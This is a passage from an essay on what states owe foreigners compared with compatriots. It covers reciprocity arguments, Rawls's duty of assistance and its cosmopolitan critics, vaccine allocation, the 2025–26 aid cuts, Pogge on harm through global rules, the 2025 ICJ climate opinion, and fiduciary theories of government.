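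Supply chains extend the problem beyond a few rich investors. Suppose a hospital in Lisbon buys its surgical gloves from a factory in Malaysia. Its patients rely on Malaysians to uphold the law, since the factory cannot export gloves reliably if people break into it or ignore its contracts. The hospital pays for the gloves, but that does not show that it owes the workers nothing more. It also pays its cleaners, and Sangiovanni thinks they have a claim to more than their wages because the surgeons and patients rely on them to uphold the law.

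I would not infer that Portugal owes the glove makers everything it owes its cleaners. If the factory closed, the hospital could probably buy gloves elsewhere, but it could not replace the population that obeys Portuguese law. The cleaners uphold nearly all the institutions that patients rely on, while the glove makers uphold a few. But this is a difference of degree, which suggests that the glove makers have a partial claim, such as to safe factories and a decent share of the price.

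In *Reciprocity, Equality and International Justice* (2014), Maffettone argues that Sangiovanni's list of essential goods is too short, and that states often depend on the international system to provide the goods on any such list. According to Bost, his examples include clean air, a stable climate and financial security. Portugal cannot secure a stable climate by itself, however well its citizens cooperate. Maffettone also points out that people in exporting industries pay their taxes out of what foreign customers spend. This second point is less persuasive, because a customer who buys a Portuguese shirt has not agreed to uphold anything in Portugal and has already received the shirt in return for the money.

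Klosko accepts some of this. He thinks that if stopping global warming required people everywhere to restrict their energy use, it could create duties to redistribute across borders, and so might measures against disease or terrorism. Writing in 2009, he did not think these threats were severe enough yet, an empirical judgement that would be harder to defend after the covid pandemic. He similarly concedes that a country that needs its allies to survive may have duties to their citizens, though he thought the United States could protect itself without its NATO allies.

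As things stood, though, he thought that people could live acceptable lives without the benefits of international cooperation, such as better conditions for trade, while nobody can do without protection from violence. He added that states carry out this cooperation, so individuals in different countries do not interact directly. But most fellow citizens do not interact directly either. A pensioner in Porto and a nurse in Lisbon may have no connection beyond paying taxes to the same government. They differ from foreigners because they must obey that government and can vote for it, whereas no comparable body governs people in different countries.

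### Contributors without the right passport

Klosko says that people owe these special duties to others because they participate in the same scheme, not because they are fellow citizens. Reciprocity supports favouring contributors, whatever their citizenship. It looks like an argument for favouring citizens because the two groups largely overlap in most countries.

This matters for migrants who have no legal right to live where they do. Suppose a man crosses a border illegally and then works for ten years, paying taxes and obeying every other law. A citizen who has broken one law does not lose her claim to a fair return, so it is not clear why he should have none. The state might reply that he joined the scheme without permission, and that people cannot acquire claims by providing services nobody asked for, just as you do not have to pay a stranger who washes your windscreen at a traffic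 light. That reply is reasonable in the man's first month, but much weaker after ten years in which employers have wanted his work and the state has knowingly taken his taxes.

The argument can also count against citizens. Bost reports that Chris Armstrong asks why citizens who live abroad and contribute nothing should have a claim at all. Suppose Portugal has one free place left on a nursing course. The applicants are the Brazilian, who has now worked in Lisbon for ten years, and a Portuguese citizen who left the country at the age of two and has never paid Portuguese taxes. Reciprocity favours the Brazilian, so a government that gave the citizen the place because of her passport would need a different argument.

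## How much is owed to foreigners: limited assistance or distributive justice

Nagel thinks a state owes foreigners humanitarian aid and respect for their basic rights, but not equality. Rawls reached a similar conclusion in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he extended his theory of justice to foreign policy, and he was more exact about when the duty to help ends. He thought rich countries must help poor ones until those countries can govern themselves decently, and may then stop. Several philosophers who had taken their idea of justice from Rawls thought he ended the duty far too early.

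### A duty that ends

Rawls imagined representatives of different peoples, meaning societies with their own territory and government, choosing rules for their dealings with one another. They choose without knowing how large, rich or powerful their own people is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight principles he thought they would accept. Most resemble ordinary international law, such as keeping treaties, staying out of one another's affairs and fighting only in self-defence. The eighth is a duty to assist peoples whose conditions prevent them from having a just or decent government.

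Rawls called these peoples burdened societies. They may lack trained officials, technology, money or a tradition of honest government. Assistance should make them "well-ordered", which for Rawls includes liberal democracies and some undemocratic societies that respect human rights and consult their members. Once every society is well-ordered, no people owes another any further transfer. Rawls would still object to a gap in wealth if it let rich peoples dictate treaties to poor ones, but not to the gap itself. He believed that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions, so he doubted that money would be the main form of help. On his view, an oil state with a broken government may need assistance when a poor country with a good government does not.

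Rawls imagines two well-ordered countries that start with the same wealth and population. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be unacceptable to tax the industrial country to benefit the pastoral one, since each had made its own choice, and the duty of assistance requires no such tax.

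Within a state, Rawls defended a much more demanding rule, the difference principle, which permits inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the worst-off group. Suppose both countries began with 20,000 euros a head and the industrial one now has 40,000. Under a global difference principle, the industrial country would have to transfer money if doing so could make the pastoral country's poorest people better off without shrinking the total much. The same requirement would apply the next year, and again when the two countries had 80,000 and 60,000, because the principle sets no level at which the poorer side has enough.

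Part of the apparent unfairness in the example comes from measuring only money. The pastoral people took some of their wealth as free time, and a sensible global principle could count free time as a benefit, which would reduce what the industrial country owed them. The example also treats a country as if it were one person living with the results of his own decision, but a girl born in the pastoral country 25 years after the decision took no part in it. Kok-Chor Tan, a critic of Rawls, objected that this problem is even worse where the government is not democratic, because people can then be poor through policies they had no say in. Rawls has good reason to want countries to bear some of the costs of their choices, since otherwise the thrifty would always pay for the rest. But that reason supports limiting transfers more clearly than it supports having none, and it hardly applies to countries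 that did not start out equal.

### Birthplace and world trade

Charles Beitz (1979) and Thomas Pogge (1989) argued that Rawls should have applied the difference principle to the whole world. Rawls had already counted class and natural talent as morally arbitrary, and Pogge called nationality "just one further deep contingency" of the same kind. A child doesn't choose to be born in Malawi any more than she chooses to be born to a cleaner. If institutions must justify the advantages that a surgeon's daughter in Lisbon has over a cleaner's daughter there, it seems they should also justify the advantages that both girls have over a girl in Malawi.

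This argument needs another premise, because Rawls never said that justice must correct all bad luck. He applied his principles to the basic structure of a society, the main institutions that divide the benefits of cooperation among its members. If explorers found Atlantis and its people were poor, those people would be unlucky, but Rawlsians of every kind would deny that they had been victims of an unfair division, because they had never shared any institutions with us. Beitz and Pogge therefore argued that world trade is already a basic structure, because international institutions allocate its gains and set the terms on which people in different countries deal with one another. Beitz concluded that the people choosing principles of justice should not know which country they belong to.

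The political philosopher Brian Barry answered in 1982 that trade alone does not create a cooperative scheme of the relevant kind, even though free exchange presumably benefits both sides. People traded pots and weapons in prehistory, but nobody thinks the Beaker Folk formed a single enterprise with their trading partners, and Barry argued that the spice trade did not unite East and West either.

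Barry is right that simple trade does not create duties of distributive justice. A Portuguese family that buys Indian pepper has paid for it, and buying more would not entitle the seller to a Portuguese pension. His examples, such as the Beaker Folk's trade in pots, apply less well to modern trade, which has rules that set patent terms and penalties for breaking them. Cohen and Sabel derived a limited duty from such rules, but it falls short of the worldwide difference principle that Beitz wanted.

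Tan (2006), in *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*, argues that Rawls never fully explained why reciprocity should demand so much less abroad than at home. Rawls used "reciprocity" to mean that citizens owe one another terms they can all reasonably accept. He therefore rejected a welfare state that guarantees everyone a basic minimum but ignores inequality above it. He thought the worst-off could reasonably refuse this arrangement, because the better-off would be gaining at their expense when a feasible alternative would give the worst-off more. Yet he thought the duty of assistance was enough to satisfy reciprocity between peoples. Tan argues that we also owe foreigners a justification for any global order we help impose on them.

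Rawls could answer that a state's laws affect people's shares far more than the rules between states do. But that is a difference of degree, so his sharp distinction between duties to citizens and duties to foreigners would hold only at a particular stage of international politics. Duties to foreigners would be stronger in a world with more binding common rules.

### A limit on keeping vaccines

Duties to foreigners are easier to compare when the good is scarce and its effects are countable, as with Covid vaccines in 2021. That year, in *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues proposed the Fair Priority for Residents framework. Under this framework, a government may keep doses for its own residents for as long as it needs them to bring deaths down to the level of a bad influenza season, provided that it also takes reasonable public health measures.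 After that, it must do its part in sharing them. Emanuel and his colleagues chose influenza because societies accept the risk of a bad season without emergency measures such as severe lockdowns. The percentage of people who must be vaccinated to reach that level depends on the virus and the vaccine.

Suppose that a country of 10 million people loses 2,000 of them in a bad influenza season. Without vaccination, Covid would kill 30,000 in the coming year, and full vaccination would prevent 95 per cent of those deaths. These figures are invented, and the example ignores any effect of vaccination on the spread of infection.

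| Group | People | Deaths if unvaccinated | Deaths if vaccinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 2 million | 27,000 | 1,350 |
| Middle-aged | 3 million | 2,700 | 135 |
| Young | 5 million | 300 | 15 |

Vaccinating only the old leaves 4,350 deaths, more than twice the influenza level. Vaccinating the middle-aged as well reduces deaths to 1,785. If the country has enough vaccine for everybody, it must now give away the remaining 5 million courses. Using them on its own young people would save 285 lives. The same courses could cover the old and the middle-aged in a neighbouring country with the same population and no vaccine, saving about 28,200 lives.

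People who think governments should do more for their own residents object that the country's taxpayers paid for the vaccine, or that its scientists invented it. Emanuel and colleagues considered and rejected both objections. Taxpayers do seem to have a claim to their money back, which the government could meet by selling the surplus at cost, but this doesn't entitle them to doses that would do almost no good at home. Another objection is that deaths are only part of the damage. *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?* points to the unemployment, school dropouts and hunger that followed from closing factories and schools. The framework's supporters can reply that nobody closes schools for influenza, so a government that has brought deaths down to that level no longer needs to. This reply is less convincing where a new variant might push deaths up again within weeks, and there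 a prudent government might keep some doses in reserve.

The opposite objection is that the framework lets governments keep too much. Ordinary medical principles put the people at highest risk first, wherever they live. Suppose the country has only 5 million courses. The framework lets it keep them all, because it needs them to get below 2,000 deaths. But the 3 million courses that go to its middle-aged people save 2,565 lives there, and would save about 26,500 in the neighbouring country, mostly among the old. To defend keeping them, a government has to count each resident's life as worth more than ten foreigners' lives.

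The first 2 million courses raise no such difficulty. They would save as many old people at home as next door, so even a very slight partiality justifies using them at home. A defender of the framework could say that getting residents out of an emergency is a government's special job, and that 4,350 deaths is still an emergency. But the neighbour's emergency is much worse, and the influenza line leaves it out because it measures only conditions at home.

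Other writers accept limited partiality without specifying where it should stop. According to *Global Interdependence, Just Vaccine Allocation, and Compensatory Justice*, Ferguson and Caplan hold that duties to humanity do not automatically outweigh duties to one's own community, and that a "limited nationalism" can accommodate both. *COVID-19 Pandemic and Equal Access to Vaccines* reports the view that national partiality is fair if it neither violates human rights nor makes poverty worse. Neither view gives a health minister much guidance on allocating a shipment. Emanuel and colleagues do specify when a country should start sharing, although the point they choose is too late.

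### The aid cuts

The cuts to foreign aid in 2025 and 2026 test what rich countries think they owe in ordinary times. The main donors in the OECD, a body made up mostly of rich countries, gave 215.1 billion dollars of official development assistance in 2024, or 0.34 per cent of their combined national income (OECD 2026). In 2025 they gave 174.3 billion, or 0.26 per cent. After adjusting for prices and exchange rates, this was a fall of 23.1 per cent, the largest annual fall on record. American aid fell by 56.9 per cent, which accounted for about three-quarters of the total decline, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than the 0.7 per cent that the United Nations asks of rich countries. The OECD will publish final figures in December 2026.

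In June, the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecast a further fall in aid of 6.9 per cent this year, to 152 billion dollars. That would be 0.23 per cent of national income on a measure that subtracts loan repayments. The cuts are large where people are poorest. Direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3 per cent in 2025, and the OECD expects it to fall another 11.6 per cent in 2026. It expects health aid to fall by 29 to 46 per cent between 2024 and 2026. Malawi gets about 60 per cent of its health spending from abroad and stands to lose half of its direct health aid. Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters* argued that an earlier, slightly milder OECD forecast was better read as a best case.

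*Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* (Barreix Sibils, Anderle and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* this month, estimates how many people will die because of cuts to development aid. The researchers first compared aid and death rates in 59 low-income and lower-middle-income countries from 2002 to 2021, controlling for each country's fixed characteristics, shocks that hit every country in a given year, and changes in factors such as income, war and schooling. Age-adjusted death rates were 24 per cent lower when a country received more than about 52 dollars of aid per person a year than when it received 12 dollars or less, and death rates among children under five were 33 per cent lower.

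The researchers then simulated the years 2026 to 2030 twice, once with aid held at its 2023 level and once with it falling every year. The second simulation had 7.56 million more deaths (uncertainty interval 5.5 to 9.7 million), including 1.44 million among children under five.

The estimate assumes that the past association between aid and survival was causal, and that taking aid away raises deaths by as much as giving it lowered them. But donors may, for instance, have sent more money to governments that were already getting better at running clinics, in ways the model does not capture. The team tested the model on deaths from traffic injuries, which aid should barely affect, and reported that its findings held up. The estimate also depends on the assumed size of the cuts. The simulation puts aid about 45 per cent below its 2023 level by 2028, whereas the OECD's figures for all aid imply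 a fall of about 37 per cent. But health and humanitarian aid are falling faster than the total, so the larger fall may be more accurate for the programmes that keep people alive.

The earlier *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Oliveira Ferreira de Sales and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the total depends on such choices. It used a similar method for the United States Agency for International Development, the main American aid agency, which has since closed, and projected about 14 million extra deaths by 2030 from the American cuts alone. The two studies share some authors, but the earlier one covered 133 countries, started a year sooner and assumed that the agency's funding would end almost completely. Both totals are too uncertain to quote to the nearest hundred thousand, but only a very large error would make the true number small enough for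 a donor to ignore.

### What each theory implies about the cuts

Rawls holds that donors may stop once the recipients are well-ordered, and few people would claim that South Sudan is well-ordered now. The OECD attributes the aid cuts to budget pressures, defence spending and domestic priorities, so they had little to do with recipients becoming well-ordered. A Rawlsian could defend a donor that replaced its grants with something better at building institutions. The evidence partly supports Rawls's emphasis on government. High aid was associated with a 45 per cent fall in deaths of young children in better-governed countries, compared with 16 per cent in worse-governed ones. But a 16 per cent fall still means many fewer children dying, and it suggests that aid helps even where institutions are poor.

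Nagel's humanitarian duty depends on need and on what the donor can afford. The fall in aid from 0.34 to 0.26 per cent of national income amounts to 40 dollars a year for someone earning 50,000. It is hard to see how Nagel could call that too much to ask. The same goes for Blake, who thinks foreigners have a claim to the conditions of an autonomous life.

Goodin argues that all states are jointly responsible for people whose own state cannot protect them, so a donor that cuts its aid might hope that others will step in. In 2025 the five largest donors all cut their aid at once, for the first time on record, so none of them could reasonably count on another to do so. Norway, which gave 1.03 per cent of its national income, can say that it has done its share, but that would be harder for the United States to claim.

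Miller gives governments the most discretion, because he lets them give their own members' interests extra weight. Still, that weight would have to be very large to justify the cuts. In the simulation, the shortfall in aid over five years is about 168 billion dollars, or roughly 22,000 dollars for each extra death. A government that counted a citizen's life as worth 50 foreign lives would still have to save a citizen for every 1.1 million dollars it took from the aid budget. Some of the money may do that if it goes to a neglected hospital, but most budgets do not save lives at that rate, and a tax cut for people who are already comfortable certainly does not. Miller can therefore defend particular cuts where a recipient's government is to blame and the donor has urgent needs of its own, but not the whole reduction.

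Beitz and Tan would condemn both the cuts and the level of aid before them. Tan treats the 0.7 per cent target as a measure against absolute deprivation, so a country could meet it and still owe much more under a principle of equality. Barreix Sibils and colleagues projected that a global 3 per cent tax on billionaires' wealth, raising 343.5 billion dollars a year, would prevent 29.5 million deaths by 2030 compared with letting the cuts continue. Rawls could accept such a tax as a temporary way of paying for assistance, but a global egalitarian would want to keep it, or something like it, after the last burdened society had a working government.

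Even on a cosmopolitan view, some governments may put their own people first. Bascara (2016), in *Compatriot partiality and cosmopolitan justice*, argues that only people in poor countries may favour their compatriots' economic interests. Her reason is that the global order unjustly keeps those countries poor, which she assumes, following Pogge's later work. She compares their solidarity to that of a liberation movement and thinks it better for an oppressed group to free itself than to wait for others to free it. On this view Malawi, unlike Germany, may favour its own citizens. As it loses half its health aid, it could spend what it has on its own clinics, even if the money would save somewhat more lives in South Sudan.

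## Harm to foreigners as a limit on favouring compatriots

Many people think a government may help foreigners much less than its own citizens but may not injure foreigners for its citizens' benefit. Miller gives governments a good deal of discretion over aid, but he treats the duty not to violate anyone's basic rights as the strictest of the four duties he describes.

Pogge (1996), in *The bounds of nationalism*, accepted that governments may show special concern for their own citizens but argued that this priority is limited in scope. On his view, nationality can add to what we owe compatriots, but it cannot reduce what we owe everyone else.

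Daskal (2013), in *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties*, describes the ranking of duties that Pogge takes from common sense. Duties not to harm rank above duties to help, which are strongest towards close relatives and weakest towards "unrelated foreigners". The ranking holds only when equal amounts are at stake. For example, Pogge thinks a rich person who saves 80 dollars by declining to sponsor a child in Mali, who then predictably dies, does not act as wrongly as one who kills such a child to gain 80 dollars.

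Compatriots therefore have priority only in the lower part of the ranking. Rich countries cannot excuse any poverty they cause abroad by saying that their own citizens come first.

### How rules can do harm

In the plainest case of harm, people upstream pollute a river and poison the fish that people downstream live on. Pogge (2007), in *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, says that such cases are rare today, because severe poverty usually has many causes, including the rules people act under. When a bank repossesses a bankrupt farm and leaves the family homeless, its officials can blame the bankruptcy law and add that a more generous bank would lose out to its competitors. If the law is at fault, the people to question are those who keep it as it is.

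Pogge extends this to the international rules on trade, patents, lending and natural resources, which the governments of rich countries have done most to shape. He calls such rules unjust if they foreseeably leave people without things they have a human right to, such as enough food, and if a feasible alternative would avoid this without creating comparably serious problems. In his view, whoever imposes unjust rules harms the people who go short under them. He thinks the necessary changes are small. By his figures, the 2.7 billion people who lived on less than two dollars a day in 2001 had 1.2 per cent of the world's income, and another 0.9 per cent would have lifted all of them above that line.

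Rich countries favoured their compatriots, for example, by protecting their textile industries. Pogge (2005), in *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties*, cites an estimate by Nicholas Stern, then the World Bank's chief economist, that this protection had left developing countries with 27 million fewer jobs, about 35 for each job it saved. A country that only declined to buy foreign shirts could say that it was refusing to trade, not doing harm. That defence is weaker if, as Pogge says of the WTO's terms, rich countries kept their own barriers while requiring poor countries to remove theirs.

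Pogge gives special weight to two less familiar rules. The first, which he calls the international resource privilege, lets whoever holds power in a country sell its oil or timber and makes the buyers the legal owners. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) he compares this with a gang that overpowers the guards of a warehouse and sells the goods. The gang's customers do not own what they bought, whereas customers who buy a country's oil from a gang that has overpowered its elected government become the legal owners.

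Under the international borrowing privilege, whoever holds power can also borrow in the country's name, and later governments have to repay the money. A dictator can spend a loan on his army and leave the debt to the democracy that replaces him. Both privileges help unpopular rulers stay in power and make seizing power more profitable.

Miller thinks outsiders have only a weak duty to villagers whose own officials stole the money for clean water. But if the officials got that money by selling the villagers' oil, and outsiders bought it under rules that outsiders uphold, the strict duty may apply.

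Ending the privileges could also hurt people. Pogge himself says that the United Nations sanctions against Iraq before 2003 helped cause massive deprivation there, alongside Saddam Hussein's spending on palaces and the military. A general refusal to buy from bad rulers might do the same. One of his milder proposals avoids most of this danger. A new democracy could write into its constitution that it will not repay loans made to any future government that takes power by force. Lenders would know the risk in advance, and people planning a coup would have less to gain.

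### Worse off than what?

Harming someone normally means making her worse off, so a claim of harm needs a baseline to compare her situation with. In *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, Risse compares the present with the past. About 75 per cent of the world's people lived on less than a dollar a day, in adjusted terms, in 1820, compared with only about 20 per cent when he wrote. Life expectancy in developing countries rose from 44 to 64 years between 1950 and 1999. Risse concludes that, as far as anyone can tell, the global order has benefited the poor. He rejects a comparison with a world that Europeans never conquered, because nobody can know what that world would have been like.

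In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, Pogge replies with the example of American slavery in 1845. Even if the proportion of slaves had been falling, and slaves had been eating better and been whipped less often than before, their claim to freedom would have been no weaker. Risse had pointed out that racial oppression in America gave one group an inferior legal status, which the poor do not have. Pogge answers that slavery would have been no more acceptable if anyone who failed to repay a debt could be enslaved.

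The slavery example shows that improvement does not excuse an injustice, but not that the present order is unjust. Slavery is wrong whatever the alternatives are, whereas the rules of trade wrong a poor farmer only if other rules were available under which he would have been less poor. Pogge accepts this, and compares how people fare now with how they would fare under an order that met his minimal standard of justice.

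Patten, in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, argues that this baseline can mean two things, and that neither supports Pogge's argument. It might mean fair rules, such as equal treatment on tariffs. Pogge put deaths from poverty at 18 million a year. If only two million people a year would die under fair rules, the unfair ones would be killing 16 million a year. Patten finds this implausible, because even under fair rules many governments would neglect their poor, as some rich democracies do.

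Alternatively, the baseline might be any feasible order in which nobody is needlessly destitute. Patten imagines two countries, Rich and Poor, that trade on equal terms, with some people in Poor still destitute. If Rich could end this by keeping its own market open while letting Poor tax imports, then by this baseline Rich harms Poor by insisting on equal terms. Yet Poor's wealthy citizens might be able to end the destitution themselves. Patten thinks that calling Rich's conduct harm merely relabels a failure to help.

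Pogge has a partial reply. He says that if we discovered destitute people on Venus and did nothing, we would be failing to help them but not harming them, because we impose no institutions on them. So his duty not to harm does not cover everyone in need. But once two countries trade, on his view the richer one wrongs the poorer one by withholding almost any rule that would have helped it more, so Patten's objection applies again.

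Daskal offers a better distinction, between taking part in institutions that generate poverty and taking part in institutions that merely fail to prevent it. He argues that only the first breaks a duty not to harm. One-sided tariffs and the sale of stolen oil plausibly generate poverty, while the lack of a global tax to pay for clinics looks more like a failure to prevent it. If this is right, Pogge overstates what the duty requires, but much of his argument still holds.

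Patten's first objection also matters less here than it did for Pogge, who hoped to show that ending harm would nearly end poverty. Suppose fair rules would prevent only three million of the 18 million deaths. Governments could then argue about how far to put their own citizens first when helping to prevent the other 15 million, but not about the three million.

Joshua Cohen, whom Daskal quotes, thinks worrying about who caused the suffering is a "theological distraction from a moral disgrace" when the rich could end it cheaply. Pogge replies that many decent people are used to ignoring appeals for help but find it harder to ignore evidence that they are doing harm.

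### Whether taking part is harming

Citizens do not negotiate trade treaties, and Steinhoff (2012), in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, criticises Pogge for inferring the responsibility of individuals from that of states. Debra Satz asked whether a laid-off American steelworker is really more responsible for global poverty than a rich citizen of a poor country. Pogge answered that the steelworker certainly is not, since the elites of poor countries share responsibility for the global rules as well as for their own national ones. But he thinks ordinary citizens of rich countries who uphold and benefit from the global rules must work to reform them or compensate for the harm the rules cause.

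If the steelworker votes for fairer trade and loses, he seems to have harmed no one. But his government may still owe compensation to the foreigners it harmed, and some of that money would come from his taxes. Kis, in *The Unity of Mankind and the Plurality of States*, explains why this need not be unfair. When policemen beat a suspect, taxpayers pay the damages because they are citizens of the state that did the wrong, though hardly any of them did anything wrong themselves. The same reasoning applies when a state injures foreigners, so the limit on what governments may do does not depend on each citizen being guilty.

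### Whether harm can be outweighed

A rule against every kind of harm would forbid ordinary trade. Pogge notes that a change of fashion in a rich country can save hundreds of lives abroad by creating jobs, or kill hundreds of children by putting their parents out of work. He objects to harming people "unduly", which allows for the losses that come from fair competition. Within those limits a government may favour its own side, for example by helping its exporters win a contract.

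A harm that would ordinarily be undue may be justified if enough is at stake. Pogge's ranking applies when the stakes are equal, and the law that Goodin described let Britain requisition a Dutch ship in an extreme emergency. If opening a dam would flood an empty barn across the border and save a hundred people, the government should probably open it and pay for the barn. The same would be true if the hundred people were foreigners, so the justification doesn't depend on their nationality.

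Some philosophers think a relationship can itself count in favour of doing harm. *Do Associative Duties Really Not Matter?* distinguishes theories that deny any real tension between duties to associates and general duties from theories that accept it. Suppose a father knocks a stranger down, breaking the man's arm, to reach his daughter in a burning building. Many people would forgive him more readily than someone who did the same for a child he didn't know. If so, close ties may carry some weight even against the duty not to harm. We can't safely conclude much about states from this, because a minister doesn't have a parent's relationship with citizens, and a state usually has time to consider other ways of protecting them.

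### What colonial powers may still owe

Pogge limits his charge to the recent design of the global order, and thinks the order's effects before about 1980 have little bearing on that charge. Ypi, Goodin and Barry (2009) consider the older, colonial history in *Associative Duties, Global Justice, and the Colonies*. They accept that killing, forced labour and the removal of resources call for reparation, and also make a separate argument from the political relationship between colonies and their rulers.

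Nagel, Blake and Sangiovanni hold, for different reasons, that people owe one another equality when they live under and sustain the same state. Colonial subjects lived under the same state as the colonising country's citizens. France treated Algeria as part of its territory until 1962, yet for most of that period it denied most Algerians full political rights. If sharing a state creates a claim to a fair share of what it produces, the Algerians had that claim and France did not meet it. Independence did not cancel what France already owed, just as an employer still owes a dismissed worker any unpaid wages. France would owe this debt even if colonial rule had involved no theft or killing.

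The argument is awkward for defenders of compatriot priority because it relies on their own premises. Nagel said that colonial rulers did, in a sense, act in their subjects' name, though he could have denied it.

This limit is harder to apply to old wrongs. Moore (2016), who surveys theories of colonial injustice, notes that reparation is especially difficult for wrongs that span generations and involve collective agents. Most of those who lost and most of those who gained are dead. But states do keep old commitments, and in 2015 Britain finished repaying the money it had borrowed in 1835 to compensate slave owners. The amount owed is harder to settle, because it depends on what equal treatment within the empire would have required and on how much of the loss persists. Whatever the amount, a former ruler would owe it to particular foreigners, and could not treat it as charity to be given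 only after meeting its own citizens' needs.

### The 2025 opinion on climate change

International law already forbids some kinds of harm to foreigners, no matter how much a state's own citizens gain from it. In March 2023 the United Nations General Assembly, at Vanuatu's urging, asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change and what the legal consequences are if they fail. The court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025 in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*.

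The court held that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a climate treaty, requires them to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system. They must act with due diligence and use all the means at their disposal, a standard the court called stringent. A state may break this duty by failing to take appropriate action on emissions, including by producing fossil fuels, licensing exploration for them or subsidising them. A government that licenses a coal mine therefore can't defend itself merely by showing that the mine brings its own citizens jobs and cheap electricity.

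The court also rejected the excuse that every state contributes to the harm. An injured state may hold each state that has broken its duty responsible for that state's own wrongful conduct. A state in breach must stop, and may have to guarantee that it will not repeat the breach. If the breach caused the injury, the state owes full reparation, which can mean restoring what it damaged, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong.

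The duty still allows some harm. Due diligence concerns how a state behaves, so a state that takes the required care may emit some greenhouse gas without breaking the law. The standard also varies with a state's means and responsibilities, which gives Malawi more latitude than Germany. Like Pogge's baseline, the standard compares what a state did with what it ought to have done.

Proving an injury is harder. The court required a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and the damage. It said this link is harder to prove for climate change than for local pollution, but not impossible, and left it to be decided case by case. If a cyclone destroyed a harbour in Vanuatu, lawyers would have to show how much climate change had worsened the cyclone and how much of that was due to one state's breach. The court named no state as a wrongdoer, set no compensation amounts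 and did not fix the date from which past emissions count. Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, though here the court was interpreting duties that do bind them.

It deals with environmental damage, where scientists can trace a good part of the causal chain. It also does not decide whether trade rules or buying a dictator's oil harm the poor. To bring Pogge's broader charge under the same principle, governments would first have to agree on which economic rules are fair and who is responsible when a country's own rulers add to the harm.

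## Governments as fiduciaries, and what they owe to foreigners

In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" when it discussed fairness between generations. The Israeli lawyer Eyal Benvenisti had already built a theory of the state around that phrase. In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) argues that the opinion supports his rejection of a purely domestic view of governments' responsibilities. But the court was discussing later generations, while his theory is chiefly about foreigners alive now, so the two may agree less than the shared phrase suggests.

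If a government is a trustee, its duty to put its own people first depends on who its beneficiaries are. A trustee who gives a beneficiary's money to a needier stranger breaks the trust, so a government whose only beneficiaries are its citizens seems bound to favour them over foreigners.

### Locke's trust

Locke wrote that a legislature has "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends", so the people may remove it if it acts against their trust. English judges had already used the idea of trust to limit officeholders, and James Madison later called the American federal and state governments "agents and trustees of the people". *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2015) recounts this history and notes that courts still rely on the idea. In 1962, for example, Israel's Supreme Court held that public agencies must manage their property as trustees of the citizens.

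Over the past twenty years, a group of mostly North American lawyers has developed this into public fiduciary theory, which explains a government's powers and duties by comparing it with people who hold discretionary power over others. For example, Criddle (2010) argued in *Fiduciary Administration* that American agencies represent the public by acting reasonably for its welfare rather than by following its passing wishes.

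The fiduciary theory does not depend on consent, so it appeals to people who doubt Locke's claim that residents tacitly agree to be governed. A child does not appoint her parents, but they have power over her and must use it for her good. A government may likewise owe loyalty to people who never agreed to its rule, perhaps including some foreigners, since they can also come under its power.

### Everyone subject to the state's power

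Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent, two law professors, made this argument in their book *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016) and restated it in *The Internal Morality of International Law* (Fox-Decent and Criddle 2018).

Criddle and Fox-Decent begin with people of equal standing. If one of them can impose terms on another, he wrongs her, even if he is reasonable and means well. Suppose two farmers share a stream, and every summer the stronger one decides how much water each of them takes. Even if he divides it fairly for years, the other farmer gets her share only because he chooses to give it to her. A state can cure this by making law for both farmers, but it is far stronger than either and could impose its own terms on them both. On their account, international law therefore entrusts public power to states on the condition that they use it in the name of, or on behalf of, every person subject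 to it.

Under what Criddle and Fox-Decent call the fiduciary criterion, an act of public power is legitimate only if people can understand it as an act on behalf of those it governs. A government that requires health warnings on cigarette packets limits the manufacturers' freedom of expression, but it can give them a public reason that takes their interests into account. It cannot intelligibly claim to torture a man on his own behalf. Criddle and Fox-Decent think this explains why international law allows modest limits on free speech but never torture or genocide.

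Their other test, the prohibition on unilateralism, is that no one has the right to dictate terms to an equal. One state may not invade another or run its affairs, and states in a dispute must negotiate in good faith and, if necessary, go to an impartial third party. This test concerns who may decide, so a decision can fail it and still benefit people. If a rich country seized its neighbour's failing hospitals and ran them well, the patients might have no complaints about their care, but the country would still have had no right to take over.

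If the crew of a Portuguese frigate arrests a Somali smuggler and holds him on board, Portugal has power over him and so owes him humane treatment and due process. It sounds strained to say that Portugal detains him on his own behalf. Fox-Decent and Criddle answer that Portugal acts for humanity, which includes him, and that it can claim to do so only if it gives him basic legal protection.

They apply similar reasoning to refugees. International law divides the earth's surface among states, so if every other state could turn away a person whose own state drives her out, she would be trespassing wherever she went. No one could claim to have divided the earth that way on behalf of humanity. States must therefore not send refugees back to danger. This duty falls on the state the refugee has reached, whereas Goodin gave a similar duty to all states together.

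The theory lets a government favour its citizens over foreigners who are outside its power. Portugal, for example, may pay pensions to its citizens and not to Mozambicans in Maputo. It has much less freedom to favour them over foreigners who are under its laws. Public authorities must treat like cases alike, so if Portugal denies a Brazilian worker in Lisbon something it gives his Portuguese colleagues, it needs a reason it could offer him. It also may not act alone when its policies would damage the rights of people across a border. It would have to negotiate, and could presumably argue for its own citizens' interests, but it could not decide the dispute itself.

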